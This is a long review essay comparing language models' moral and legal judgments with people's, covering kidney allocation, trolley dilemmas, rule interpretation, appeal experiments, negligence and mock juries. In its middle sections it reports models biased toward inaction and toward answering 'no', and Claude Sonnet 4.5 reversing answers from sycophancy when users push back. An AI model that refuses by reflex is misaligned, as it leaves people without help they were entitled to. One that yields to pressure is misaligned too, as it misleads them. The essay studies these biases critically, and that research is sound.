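67.6% of people chose Patient A when asked who should get the kidney. Models with extended reasoning chose Patient A 9.4% of the time, and other models 24.7% of the time. Nearly all the models usually left the decision to chance. The models also rated a decision based on Patient B's habits as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9).

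Hosseini and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the models' preference for chance. It persisted when the option read "flip a coin", and when the team asked about the kidney without asking about responsibility. When a model had called Patient B highly responsible but still chose the random option, its written reasoning usually mentioned the responsibility but gave priority to equal treatment. This reasoning may not show what produced the choice, but it fits the unfairness ratings.

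A few models differed from the others but still did not match people. Llama-4-Scout almost always chose Patient A and never chose at random, whereas about a third of people did choose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people overall, but it gave the kidney to Patient B about 20% of the time, whereas 3.2% of people did.

The models' ratings also depended much more than people's on what Patient B could have known. People's ratings hardly changed between a patient who knew the risks and one who had no way of finding out. The models' ratings of responsibility and fault fell sharply when the patient had no way of finding out, and about as far when someone had wrongly told the patient that the habit was safe. On this point, the models' ratings fit Shaver's theory of blame, which emphasizes foreknowledge, more closely than people's did.

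Extended reasoning raised the responsibility ratings in five of the seven model families that the team could test with and without it, but it did not bring the models' choice of patient closer to people's. The pattern also held for lung cancer and hip replacements, for which there were no human answers to compare. Doctors and ethicists disagree about whether a patient's habits should count at all, so these results don't show that the models are wrong. But a hospital could find that a model's judgements of responsibility resemble people's and still get a recommendation that most people would not have made.

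### Doing nothing, saying "no" and pulling the lever

The first study in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as in saving water during a drought, and the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas on topics such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and on these the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing.

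In a trolley problem, doing nothing also obeys the rule against killing, so a model that refuses to act could be following that rule. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, which suggests a bias towards inaction itself.

The models' tendency to answer "no" however a question is phrased is a separate bias. A second study, with 474 new participants and carefully reworded dilemmas, found both biases in the models again, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. In a third study, which used everyday conflicts from the same Reddit forum as the benchmark, the models still showed both biases and people showed neither.

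The last study suggests that the biases come from chatbot training. The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one further trained as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong biases. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, blames training that rewards whatever companies and users consider good behaviour in a chatbot. This is plausible, since a cautious "no" rarely looks like a bad answer when judged on its own, but the evidence comes from only one family of models.

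*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) found nearly the opposite. The study considers GPT as an aid to legal decisions and tests it on 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas. On average, people chose to intervene, sacrificing some to save others, in 52% of cases, and the GPT models did so in 64%. The GPT average understates the gap for the newer models because GPT-3.5 supplied 60% of the answers. GPT-4 intervened 79% of the time and o3-mini 76%, which implies about 54% for GPT-3.5.

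The study's significance test overstates the strength of the evidence. It appears to count each dilemma's human average once for every GPT answer, which treats 41 averages as more than 20,000 data points. The individual dilemmas are better evidence that GPT and people differ, because the two gave similar answers to very few of them. GPT also underestimated how often people would refuse to sacrifice someone.

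The two studies need not contradict each other. One used realistic dilemmas, often about rules or policies, while the other used mostly trolley problems, in which the number of lives at stake is explicit and the standard arguments are common online. The models and the wording of the questions also differed. Someone who read only one of the studies could easily draw the wrong general conclusion about whether language models tend to choose action over inaction.

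Engel and colleagues then tried to remedy this by adding written principles to the prompt. Judges must apply the law whatever their own moral views, and the team tested whether GPT would likewise follow the principles it was given. One instruction made human dignity absolute and forbade weighing lives against each other. Another told the model to save as many lives as possible. A third treated dignity as important but allowed the model to balance it against the number of lives saved.

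| Instruction | GPT-3.5 declined to decide | GPT-4 intervened | o3-mini intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 79% | 76% |
| Never weigh lives | 69% | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity and lives | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| Save the most lives | 5% | 87% | 82% |

The remedy worked properly only when the team told o3-mini never to weigh lives. GPT-3.5 mostly stopped answering when the prompt mentioned dignity, while GPT-4's answers changed little. In a dilemma about a surgeon who could cut up a healthy patient to save five others, GPT-4 chose to operate even when its instructions ruled this out. Without instructions, o3-mini chose not to operate 72% of the time.

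The team concludes that o3-mini ignores the instruction to balance. The evidence for this is weaker, because that instruction doesn't specify how often a model should intervene. It lists saving far more lives as a relevant consideration, so a model that followed it might well intervene in 73% of these dilemmas.

Success also depends on the standard used to judge the answers. When o3-mini followed the ban on weighing lives, its answers matched people's less closely than they did with no instruction. That could be right for a German court. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the government shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, and a legal tool that followed the ban on weighing lives would have to disagree with many of the people who answered these dilemmas.

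## Judging whether a written rule was broken

A ban on weighing lives is fairly easy to apply once a model accepts it. Many written rules are harder, because their wording and their purpose can point to different answers. Suppose the owner of a flat bans shoes in order to keep the floor clean. Like an order from a superior, the rule creates an obligation, but it isn't obvious what it asks of every visitor:

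| Visitor | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wears dirty boots | yes | yes |
| Has clean bare feet | no | no |
| Wears brand-new shoes | yes | no |
| Has dirty bare feet | no | yes |

Everyone should agree about the boots and the clean feet. Readers' answers about the new shoes and the dirty feet show whether they rely on the rule's wording or its purpose.

People consider both a rule's wording and its purpose, but they give the wording more weight. Flanagan and colleagues (2023) asked people whether someone had broken the rule in cases of these four kinds. When participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, breaking the wording raised the share who said yes by about 66 percentage points, and defeating the purpose raised it by 24. When they had to answer within four seconds, the figures were 48 and 39. After a wait, people counted cases like the new shoes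 as violations about 42 points more often than cases like the dirty feet, but under time pressure the gap was only 9 points. One explanation is that people react first to the moral side of the case and suppress that reaction if they have time.

### New stories and published ones

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) used the same design to test whether language models can apply rules or merely repeat published answers. They took four rules, about shoes indoors, dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals, and wrote new stories to match the published ones. In the published restaurant story, a blind man brings a guide dog, which violates only the rule's wording, and another customer brings a misbehaving monkey, which violates only its purpose of preventing disturbance. The new version has a service dog and a squawking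 parrot.

The team collected answers from 115 people and from 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. People and all four models considered both a rule's wording and its purpose, in the old stories and in new ones that none of the models could have seen in training.

Breaking a rule's wording added 3.08 points to people's ratings on a seven-point scale in the published stories but only 2.78 in the new ones. Wording also had less effect on every model's ratings in the new stories. Nunes and colleagues had expected no difference between the two sets, and they take the shared shift as a sign that the models notice subtle features of a story. But the human shift is tiny and barely statistically significant, and the models' ratings also changed between the sets in ways that people's did not.

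The main result is more reliable, but the parrot plays exactly the same part as the monkey, so the models could still have learned the pattern from the published stories. The experiment rules out rote recall, but it doesn't show how well the models would handle very different kinds of rules.

A second experiment tested four smaller and newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3, using four system prompts and presenting the rating scale in both directions. The rule's wording and purpose both affected the models' ratings in every variation. The median correlation between the models' ratings and people's average ratings was 0.91. Correlations were higher for the new stories than for the published ones, the opposite of what would be expected if the models were relying on memorisation.

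However, the correlation is weak evidence that the models use a rule's purpose. If the effects of wording and purpose in Flanagan and colleagues' delayed answers simply add up, ratings from a reader who looked only at the wording would still correlate with those answers at about 0.94 across the four kinds of case. The separate effect of purpose on the models' ratings is much better evidence that they use it.

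Models again varied less than people. Nunes and colleagues set each model's temperature so that the spread of its answers would be as close as possible to the human spread, but in the first experiment the average standard deviation was still between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, compared with 1.16 for people.

### When time should make no difference

Because hurry affects people's judgments, Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15. The models produced a single number either way, so the instruction did not change how long they could think. A model that had memorised the human results might still reproduce the effect of hurry, but one that only applied the rule should answer the same way under both instructions.

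The instruction to wait or hurry had no effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. Gemini Pro classed cases like the new shoes as violations 70% of the time when told to wait and 54% when told to hurry, and Claude 3's rate fell from 98% to 89%. Neither reproduced the human pattern for cases like the dirty feet. Among the newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed as people do, while GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 gave the rule's purpose more weight when told to wait, which people don't. These effects appeared with some system prompts but not others, unlike the effects of the rule's wording and purpose.

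Agreement with people may be a bad sign here, but it isn't clear proof of memorisation, because some of the prompts told the model that it was a participant in a study. A model could change its answers by imitating a hurried person, even if it had never seen the original results.

Users can change how much some models reason. Nunes and colleagues tested five such models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high effort. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS clearly changed. Both gave more weight to a rule's purpose as effort rose, whereas people give more weight to its wording when they have more time. With 60 runs at each level, the experiment could have missed small changes in the other three models. In a small sample of written reasoning, the models mostly discussed the wording, even in cases where only the purpose was at stake.

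### Justified exceptions

The guide dog is an easy exception because the restaurant's rule has a stated purpose, which most social rules lack. People generally disapprove of jumping a queue, for instance, but let some people through. For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Sydney Levine and other researchers gathered judgements of queue-jumping in a range of situations, then built a model in which a person's preference for keeping or breaking the rule depends on how that person evaluates the situation.

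Jin, Levine and colleagues turned cases of this kind into MoralExceptQA (2022), a test of whether language models can predict when people will allow an exception to a rule. Their best method asked a GPT model a series of questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose, and it scored about six F1 points higher than existing models. That result comes from an earlier generation of models, but the method is close to what the shoes experiment measures because its questions go beyond the rule's wording.

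More recent evidence suggests that models' readiness to make exceptions depends heavily on the rule. Sauter and Schirmer found that adding a close relationship to the context raised models' average willingness to break the rule by 16 percentage points for "Do not deprive of pleasure", 8 for "Do not deprive of freedom" and 4 for "Do not kill", but lowered it by about 1 for "Do not cheat". Stating the benefits made models about 10 points more willing to kill or break the law, but hardly affected their willingness to cheat.

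### A war crimes appeal

Professional judges don't always apply written rules as other people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 students. Participants decided an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They had to judge whether a commander who had supplied an army that committed atrocities could be guilty of aiding the crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them.

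Participants received an earlier decision, or precedent, that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The experiment also varied whether the defendant later regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. His later attitude should have had no bearing on the legal question.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. These are the approximate shares that upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences they report:

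| Version of the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports the conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent but showed no clear response to sympathy, while the judges did the reverse. Legal scholars call the first approach formalism and associate the second with legal realism, the view that morality, policy and other considerations outside the law also influence judges. None of the three groups mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so the judges' opinions look more formalist than their decisions.

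GPT-4o upheld about three quarters of the convictions when its precedent called for reversal, so "followed precedent" overstates what it did. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because most real appeals fail. The judges' figures are also questionable. The judges upheld the conviction more often when precedent was against it, which makes little sense and may be due to chance because there were so few of them.

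The team then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, sympathy still didn't affect its decisions, and it stopped responding to precedent. When they told it to take a realist approach to the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, it upheld the conviction every time and defended the precedent on policy grounds. Sympathy made a difference only when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. They consider this a step towards deciding like the judges, but they report that GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

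Twelve of the 14 repetitions with other models or settings were closer to the students than to the judges, but the gap with the students could still be large. Gemini 3 Pro's rates of upholding the conviction differed from the students' by an average of 33 points and from the judges' by about 59. A machine that always followed the precedent would differ from them by roughly 35 and 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have followed it almost always.

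Some of the newer models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran report that the sympathy cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. This contradicts their suggestion that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it could read only summaries of the longest documents.

### A road accident and a cap on damages

Few judges see a war crimes case, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment about a more ordinary dispute. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had asked 61 US federal judges which state's law should decide the damages for a passenger badly hurt in a car accident. Her damages for pain and suffering were $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

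Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived. The experimenters also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, with both people always living in the other state, and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

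| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' 52% is close to chance, but their decisions leaned towards full damages. They applied the Kansas cap in only 31% of cases, when the law called for it in 46%. In South Dakota, when the law led to full damages, they followed it 54% or 75% of the time, depending on who was sympathetic. When it led to the cap, they followed it only 18% or 33% of the time. The materials described the passenger's injuries in gruesome detail, and many judges may have thought it unjust to leave her with a third of her losses. A preference for the law of the place where the accident happened could also explain some of this, because the design doesn't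 fully separate the two explanations.

GPT-4.1 reached almost the same score in a completely different way, by choosing the shared home state every time. It was therefore always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick instead tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did.

Sympathy for one side had no significant effect on the judges this time. This is a reason to be cautious about the war crimes result, which came from half as many people.

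Posner and Saran also doubt that all the judges' departures from the expected answer were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to weigh, including the place of the injury, and one judge made a reasonable argument for Kansas based on where the accident, car rental and medical treatment took place. If the four versions of each state's cases count equally, the judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. The comparison under Wyoming's firm rule is fairer, and GPT-5 still does better there, but by 23 points instead of 48. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

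### Which people a model should match

Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o's similarity to the students counts against it as a judge. If it were a better judge than the professionals, they say, then so were the students, and hardly anyone would accept that. But the experiment measured only a small part of what makes a good judge. The students could be better at applying a precedent and worse at the rest of the job, such as managing a trial or handling a case that no precedent fits.

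The case for matching judges is that their departures from the rules can prevent unjust or absurd results, which depends on the departures being good ones. Posner and Saran themselves cite a study of bail in New York, where the law allowed judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, but many judges also considered other things. A statistical model with the same information could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime, while a model trained to copy those judges would have repeated their mistakes.

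Ordinary readers are also a relevant standard, because US courts often ask what a law's words would mean to them. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has tried consulting a language model on such a question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested this in *Prompting from the bench* (2025) with 138 items based on real insurance contracts, which 1,338 Americans had already interpreted. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's, and small changes in the format of a question could reverse them. The match was much poorer than in the experiments on shoes and dogs, where the wording and purpose of the rules are plain, whereas insurance disputes are often about whether a word covers a borderline case.

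*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes there is one. If readers are split over whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a park's ban, a single answer hides the split, even if it is the majority's. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) argue that even a perfect match with ordinary people would not make a ruling legitimate, because applying legal terms involves value judgements that a crowd has no democratic authority to make.

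The right group to compare a model with seems to depend on the purpose. It is natural to use ordinary readers when testing whether a rule gives people fair warning, and judges when predicting what a court will do. A model that decides cases itself needs a standard for when to depart from a rule, and either group's answers can inform the choice of that standard but not settle it.

### What else can change the verdict

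Whichever standard a model follows, its verdict should not depend on how someone presents the case. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gave models 57 rules either one at a time or all together. The models found a rule broken less often when they saw it among the others, so an auditor could get a more lenient result by asking about all the rules at once. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged whether AI responses complied with 56 written rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the scenarios. Disagreement was worst on vague rules, such as the rule that responses should show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

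A good judge should also be open to arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 set-ups of language models as judges on 15 hard cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and each judge read the facts and one argument per side, with the two arguments written by different models.

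Because the advocates argued each side at random, a judge who cared only about the merits should let each win about half the time. For a pair of advocates, the measure is:

persuadability = |wins by one − wins by the other| / (2 × number of trials)

Persuadability runs from 0 to 0.5. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, it is 0.25. The table adds 50% to the average persuadability across all pairs to give the stronger advocate's typical win rate. It also shows how often a verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, and how often judges reversed a decision after reading a single argument against it.

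| Judge | Stronger advocate wins | Verdict changes with order | Changes after a one-sided argument | The same, when reminded of its first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last three columns) | 61% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 69% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
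| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The choice of advocate affected every judge's decisions. For the pair of advocates that differed most, the stronger one won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge. The averages in the table slightly overstate the effect because the formula counts any departure from an even split, even one that arises by chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided by coin toss would score about 54%.

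Being persuaded by a better argument isn't necessarily a fault, especially in cases where even appeal judges disagree. Some of the effect seems to come from legal content. When Suttle and Lillis gave one copy of an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, that copy beat an otherwise identical one in all eight match-ups, though mostly by small margins.

Low persuadability can also be a bad sign. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning looks the most independent in the first column, but it changed 58% of its verdicts when the sides swapped places and usually accepted a one-sided argument. It probably couldn't tell the better argument from the worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely accepted a one-sided argument when it had not yet answered the case, but it changed its answer more than half the time when the argument came as a reply to that answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy,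 a tendency to agree with the user.

The clearest fault is that some answers change when the arguments are reordered, since no legal principle makes an argument better because it comes first. For the most consistent models, though, some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time when given no arguments. At that rate, two identical runs could disagree in as many as 15% of cases, more than the 11% in which its answer changed with the order.

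GPT-5 had a perfect record on the road accident, but the case had a fairly clear answer and the experimenters wrote both sets of arguments. A fairer test of its formalism would give the better advocate to the side with the weaker legal case.

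## Judging negligence, consent and guilt

Courts often decide questions that the wording of a rule cannot settle, such as whether a driver took enough care, whether a customer consented to a charge, or what a defendant was thinking when he fired a gun. They frequently leave these to juries, so agreement with ordinary people is a more natural target for a model on these questions than it is when the model applies a precedent.

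### Four guilty minds

Most serious crimes in the United States require a culpable state of mind as well as a harmful act. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that strongly influences criminal law in most states (Vanderbilt University, 2011), names four culpable states of mind. In this table's examples, John makes his roommate a sandwich with rotten meat. The knowledge example comes from *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011), which tested people with such stories, and the other three are invented to match.

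| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants to cause the harm | John wants his roommate to fall ill |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of causing it | John is almost sure the meat is rotten but is in a rush |
| Recklessness | The person knows of a serious, unjustified risk and ignores it | John notices an odd smell and thinks the meat may be rotten |
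| Negligence | The person should have known of such a risk but didn't | John never checks meat that has been out of the fridge for days |

Knobe's chairman would count as acting knowingly, because the vice-president told him the programme would harm the environment. If an offence required only knowledge, a court could convict him without deciding whether he harmed the environment "intentionally".

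Under Colorado law in the 2010s, killing someone knowingly meant 16 to 48 years in prison, while killing someone recklessly could end in probation. Applying such a law correctly requires jurors to tell these states of mind apart. Shen and colleagues tested whether people can do this with 150 stories, covering 30 themes in five versions each. Four versions each showed a different guilty state of mind, and in the fifth the person was blameless. People sorted many of the stories as the code would classify them, but they had the most trouble telling knowledge from recklessness.

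The available answers also affect what people mean by these words. In five studies from 2017, Mott and Solomon, in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, found that mock jurors were less likely to say that someone caused harm "knowingly" when they could say "recklessly" instead. Giving them legal definitions did not remove the effect. Mentioning negligence narrowed their use of "recklessly" in a similar way. A fair comparison would therefore have to offer people and a language model the same categories.

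No published study appears to have made that comparison for the four states of mind. Researchers could start with the 150 stories, but they would also need new ones that models could not have seen in training, because the originals have been public since 2011.

### Who the reasonable person is

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed or done. This is a standard, which calls for judgement, unlike a rule such as a speed limit. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco give the example of a grocery store that has to clean up a spill. The law sets no fixed deadline, so a jury must decide how quickly a reasonable store would have acted.

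Legal scholars disagree about whether the reasonable person does what people usually do or what they ought to do. The best-known version of the second view is the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. It counts leaving out a precaution as negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose $50 of salt would remove a 1% chance that someone slips on an icy step and suffers a $20,000 injury. The expected loss is $200, so if negligence depends on costs and benefits, failing to buy the salt is negligent, even if none of the neighbours salt their steps. Ordinary people seem to mix this view with one based on common practice. Kevin Tobia, a legal scholar, asked people about quantities such as the length of a building delay and found that the amount they considered reasonable fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal.

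Jurors also have to decide how much the reasonable person should resemble the defendant. US courts often allow for a physical disability or professional experience, but are less consistent about age, gender and culture. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg studied how people treat such characteristics. In one of their 11 cases, Nadia's husband has been in jail for abusing her. He comes home drunk, says he will kill her some day and starts hitting her, and she shoots him. Each case listed 15 features of the defendant: five demographic facts, five traits or interests, and five actions.

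Fifty people marked which features a reasonable person in the same situation would share, and they selected 59% of the features. Another 50 marked which features would be different and selected only 6%, and 95% of those were actions. In Nadia's case, the most common difference was that a reasonable person would have sought help after an earlier visit to the emergency room.

Separate groups had rated how normal each feature was, how relevant it was to the outcome and how much control the defendant had over it. Normality best predicted which features people carried over. Each extra point on the seven-point normality scale multiplied the odds of carrying a feature over by 3.7. People mostly changed features that were abnormal and under the defendant's control. They seem to start with the defendant and replace the strange choices, leaving many other details undecided.

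When Wu and colleagues asked another 50 people which standard a juror should use, the generic "reasonable person" standard averaged 68 out of 100. Standards that included one of the defendant's demographic features averaged 55, and those with a trait averaged 52. But these answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, so a model that answered 55 every time would match the average but hardly any individual's answer. The team did not test models. Researchers could test them by adding or removing a feature, such as Nadia's history of abuse, and checking whether a model's standard changes as people's does.

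### Three experiments with simulated people

Judges often have to guess what ordinary people think. In one case, a judge ruled that no reasonable person would have believed a Pepsi advertisement was seriously offering a fighter jet for reward points. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) proposes checking such guesses against language models, and tests the idea by repeating three human studies with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

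Arbel treats each new session with a model as a separate participant in a randomised trial. Most of the results come from sessions in which the model was given a persona, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democrat. Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if its answers shift in the same direction as theirs when the story changes, and considers the size of the shift secondary.

The first study used Christopher Jaeger's stories about accidents that a precaution might have prevented. They varied whether 90% or 10% of people take the precaution and whether it is cheap or expensive. The second used Roseanna Sommers's story about a customer who buys something only to earn points for a trip and plans to give the item away. In one version, the clerk sells him a camera while claiming that it is a bicycle. In the other, the clerk describes the item correctly but lies about the points.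 These are the average shifts, with the models in their personas:

| What changed | What participants rated | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% take the precaution, instead of 10% | Negligence (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is cheap, instead of expensive | Negligence | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| The lie is about the points, instead of the item | How much the lie mattered (1 to 7) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
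| The lie is about the points, instead of the item | How far the customer consented (1 to 7) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

All four shifts go in the same direction for people and models, but none is close in size. When judging negligence, people and six of the seven models in this study gave more weight to common practice than to cost, although legal textbooks emphasise cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. Mistral Medium came closest to people overall, with shifts of 7.42 for common practice and 1.69 for cost.

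The effect of cost on people's judgments was too small to distinguish from zero. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or that Jaeger's study of 99 people was too small to detect a real effect. Sample size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the 95% confidence interval for people runs from −0.35 to 2.56, while the models' effect was 4.41. The design could also explain part of it, since each person judged all four combinations of practice and cost, while each model session covered only one.

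Without the personas, the models' shifts were 8.50 for common practice and 6.75 for cost, so the two factors were much closer in weight than they were with personas. Adding personas brought the effect of cost closer to people's but pushed the effect of common practice further away. A lawyer who asked the models which argument would sway a jury more could therefore get a clear answer or a fairly marginal one, depending on whether the prompt included personas.

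The consent results are harder to explain as memorised law. On the standard legal view, a lie that matters to the victim undermines consent. People said the lie about the points mattered more than the lie about the item, yet they thought the customer had consented more when he was told the lie about the points. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern for consent.

But the models saw much less consent in both versions:

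| The clerk lied about | Consent, people | Consent, models |
|---|---|---|
| The item | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| The points | 4.72 | 2.42 |

For the customer who heard the lie about the points, people's average rating was on the consent side of 4, the middle of the scale, and the models' average rating was on the other side. A court that needs a yes or no would get opposite answers from people and models, even though the models count as aligned under Arbel's test. Arbel suggests that safety training may have made the models cautious about consent, but the experiment can't confirm this.

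The third study tested whether the models answer more like ordinary people or like lawyers. In the vignette, a customer finds a $2.99 fee on every payment. The company had said there would be no fee, but the small print allowed it. People with and without legal training had rated how far the customer consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it.

The evidence is weak for Arbel's conclusion that the models mostly sound like consumers. All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent in the middle and fairness lowest, as lay people did, but the legally trained group gave the same order, so it doesn't show whose views the models reflect. Five of the eight models had average ratings closer to those of lay people than to those of the legally trained group, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.36). The models also rated the fee less fair than lay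 people did.

Separate sessions also can't rule out memorisation, because the original studies were all published before Arbel's. Arbel admits that some leakage is possible. New stories with the same structure, like those Nunes and colleagues wrote about shoes and dogs, would be a stronger test.

Arbel recommends using models mainly to identify which factors tend to matter to people, and less to predict how much they matter. Models would be most useful where a legal question depends on what people think, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. That seems a sensible limit, though the consent result shows that a model's judgment can shift in the right direction and the final answer can still be wrong.

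### How much is reasonable

Patel and colleagues tested the numbers directly. They asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities that might matter in a legal dispute. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest an ideal one. Each model gave a reasonable amount 20 times. Some of the largest differences from people's reasonable amounts were in these medians:

| Quantity | People | Models |
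|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

On 19 of the 25 questions, the models gave clearly higher or lower numbers than people. Most of these differences were moderate, and on two questions, about building delays and a coworker's inappropriate comments, no test found a difference. The team concludes that the models did fairly well and that no average was wildly different from people's. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the difference between 90 days and 10.

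The models' answers were also usually less varied. Nearly all of them gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should provide before entering a flat, while people disagreed. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. Official numbers exist for some of these questions, although Patel and colleagues doubt that models could simply look up the answers. Several US states require 24 hours' notice from landlords, and federal law generally sets a 90-day period for removing an immigrant after a final order. If the models were recalling these numbers, their answers reflected what the law says, while people were judging what seems fair. Recall can't explain all the results, because the models' answers about detention were more spread out than people's.

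Patel and colleagues see signs that the models favour governments and companies. The longer detentions and lower safety spending fit this, but other answers contradict it. The models gave lower acceptable levels for a city's fee for a permit to demonstrate, technology companies' data breaches and builders' extra costs. They also gave a lower "reasonable" likelihood that a polluting company would pollute again, which could be evidence for or against favouritism because it might reflect more trust in the company or less tolerance of pollution.

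The models' answers also resembled those of men, white people, older people and graduates slightly more than those of other groups. The team's similarity score averaged 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women, and the largest gap, for education, was less than 0.02. The differences are statistically significant, but the team repeatedly resampled the same survey answers, and enough resampling can make even a tiny difference significant. A new group of participants would better test whether the pattern is real.

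### Simulated jurors

Jurors in a criminal trial may think a defendant is probably guilty and still acquit, because they must be sure beyond reasonable doubt to convict. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) examined how LLMs judge both the likelihood of guilt and the verdict, by repeating a mock-jury experiment that Fraser and colleagues had run on people in 2023.

Each juror read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. The defendant was Black or White and worked as a landscaper or a dentist. He had one accuser or five, and the main accuser had waited 5, 20 or 35 years to report the assault. That makes 24 versions. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, for 2,304 verdicts in all. The odds ratios show how much each factor multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict from the models:

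| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of guilt | 59% | 64% |
| Guilty verdicts | 49% | 21% |
| White defendant, compared with Black | more guilty verdicts | more guilty verdicts (odds ratio 1.58) |
| Five accusers, compared with one | more guilty verdicts | more guilty verdicts (18.16) |
| Dentist, compared with landscaper | no robust effect | more guilty verdicts (1.25) |
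| Delay of 5 years, compared with 35 | no robust effect | more guilty verdicts (1.60) |

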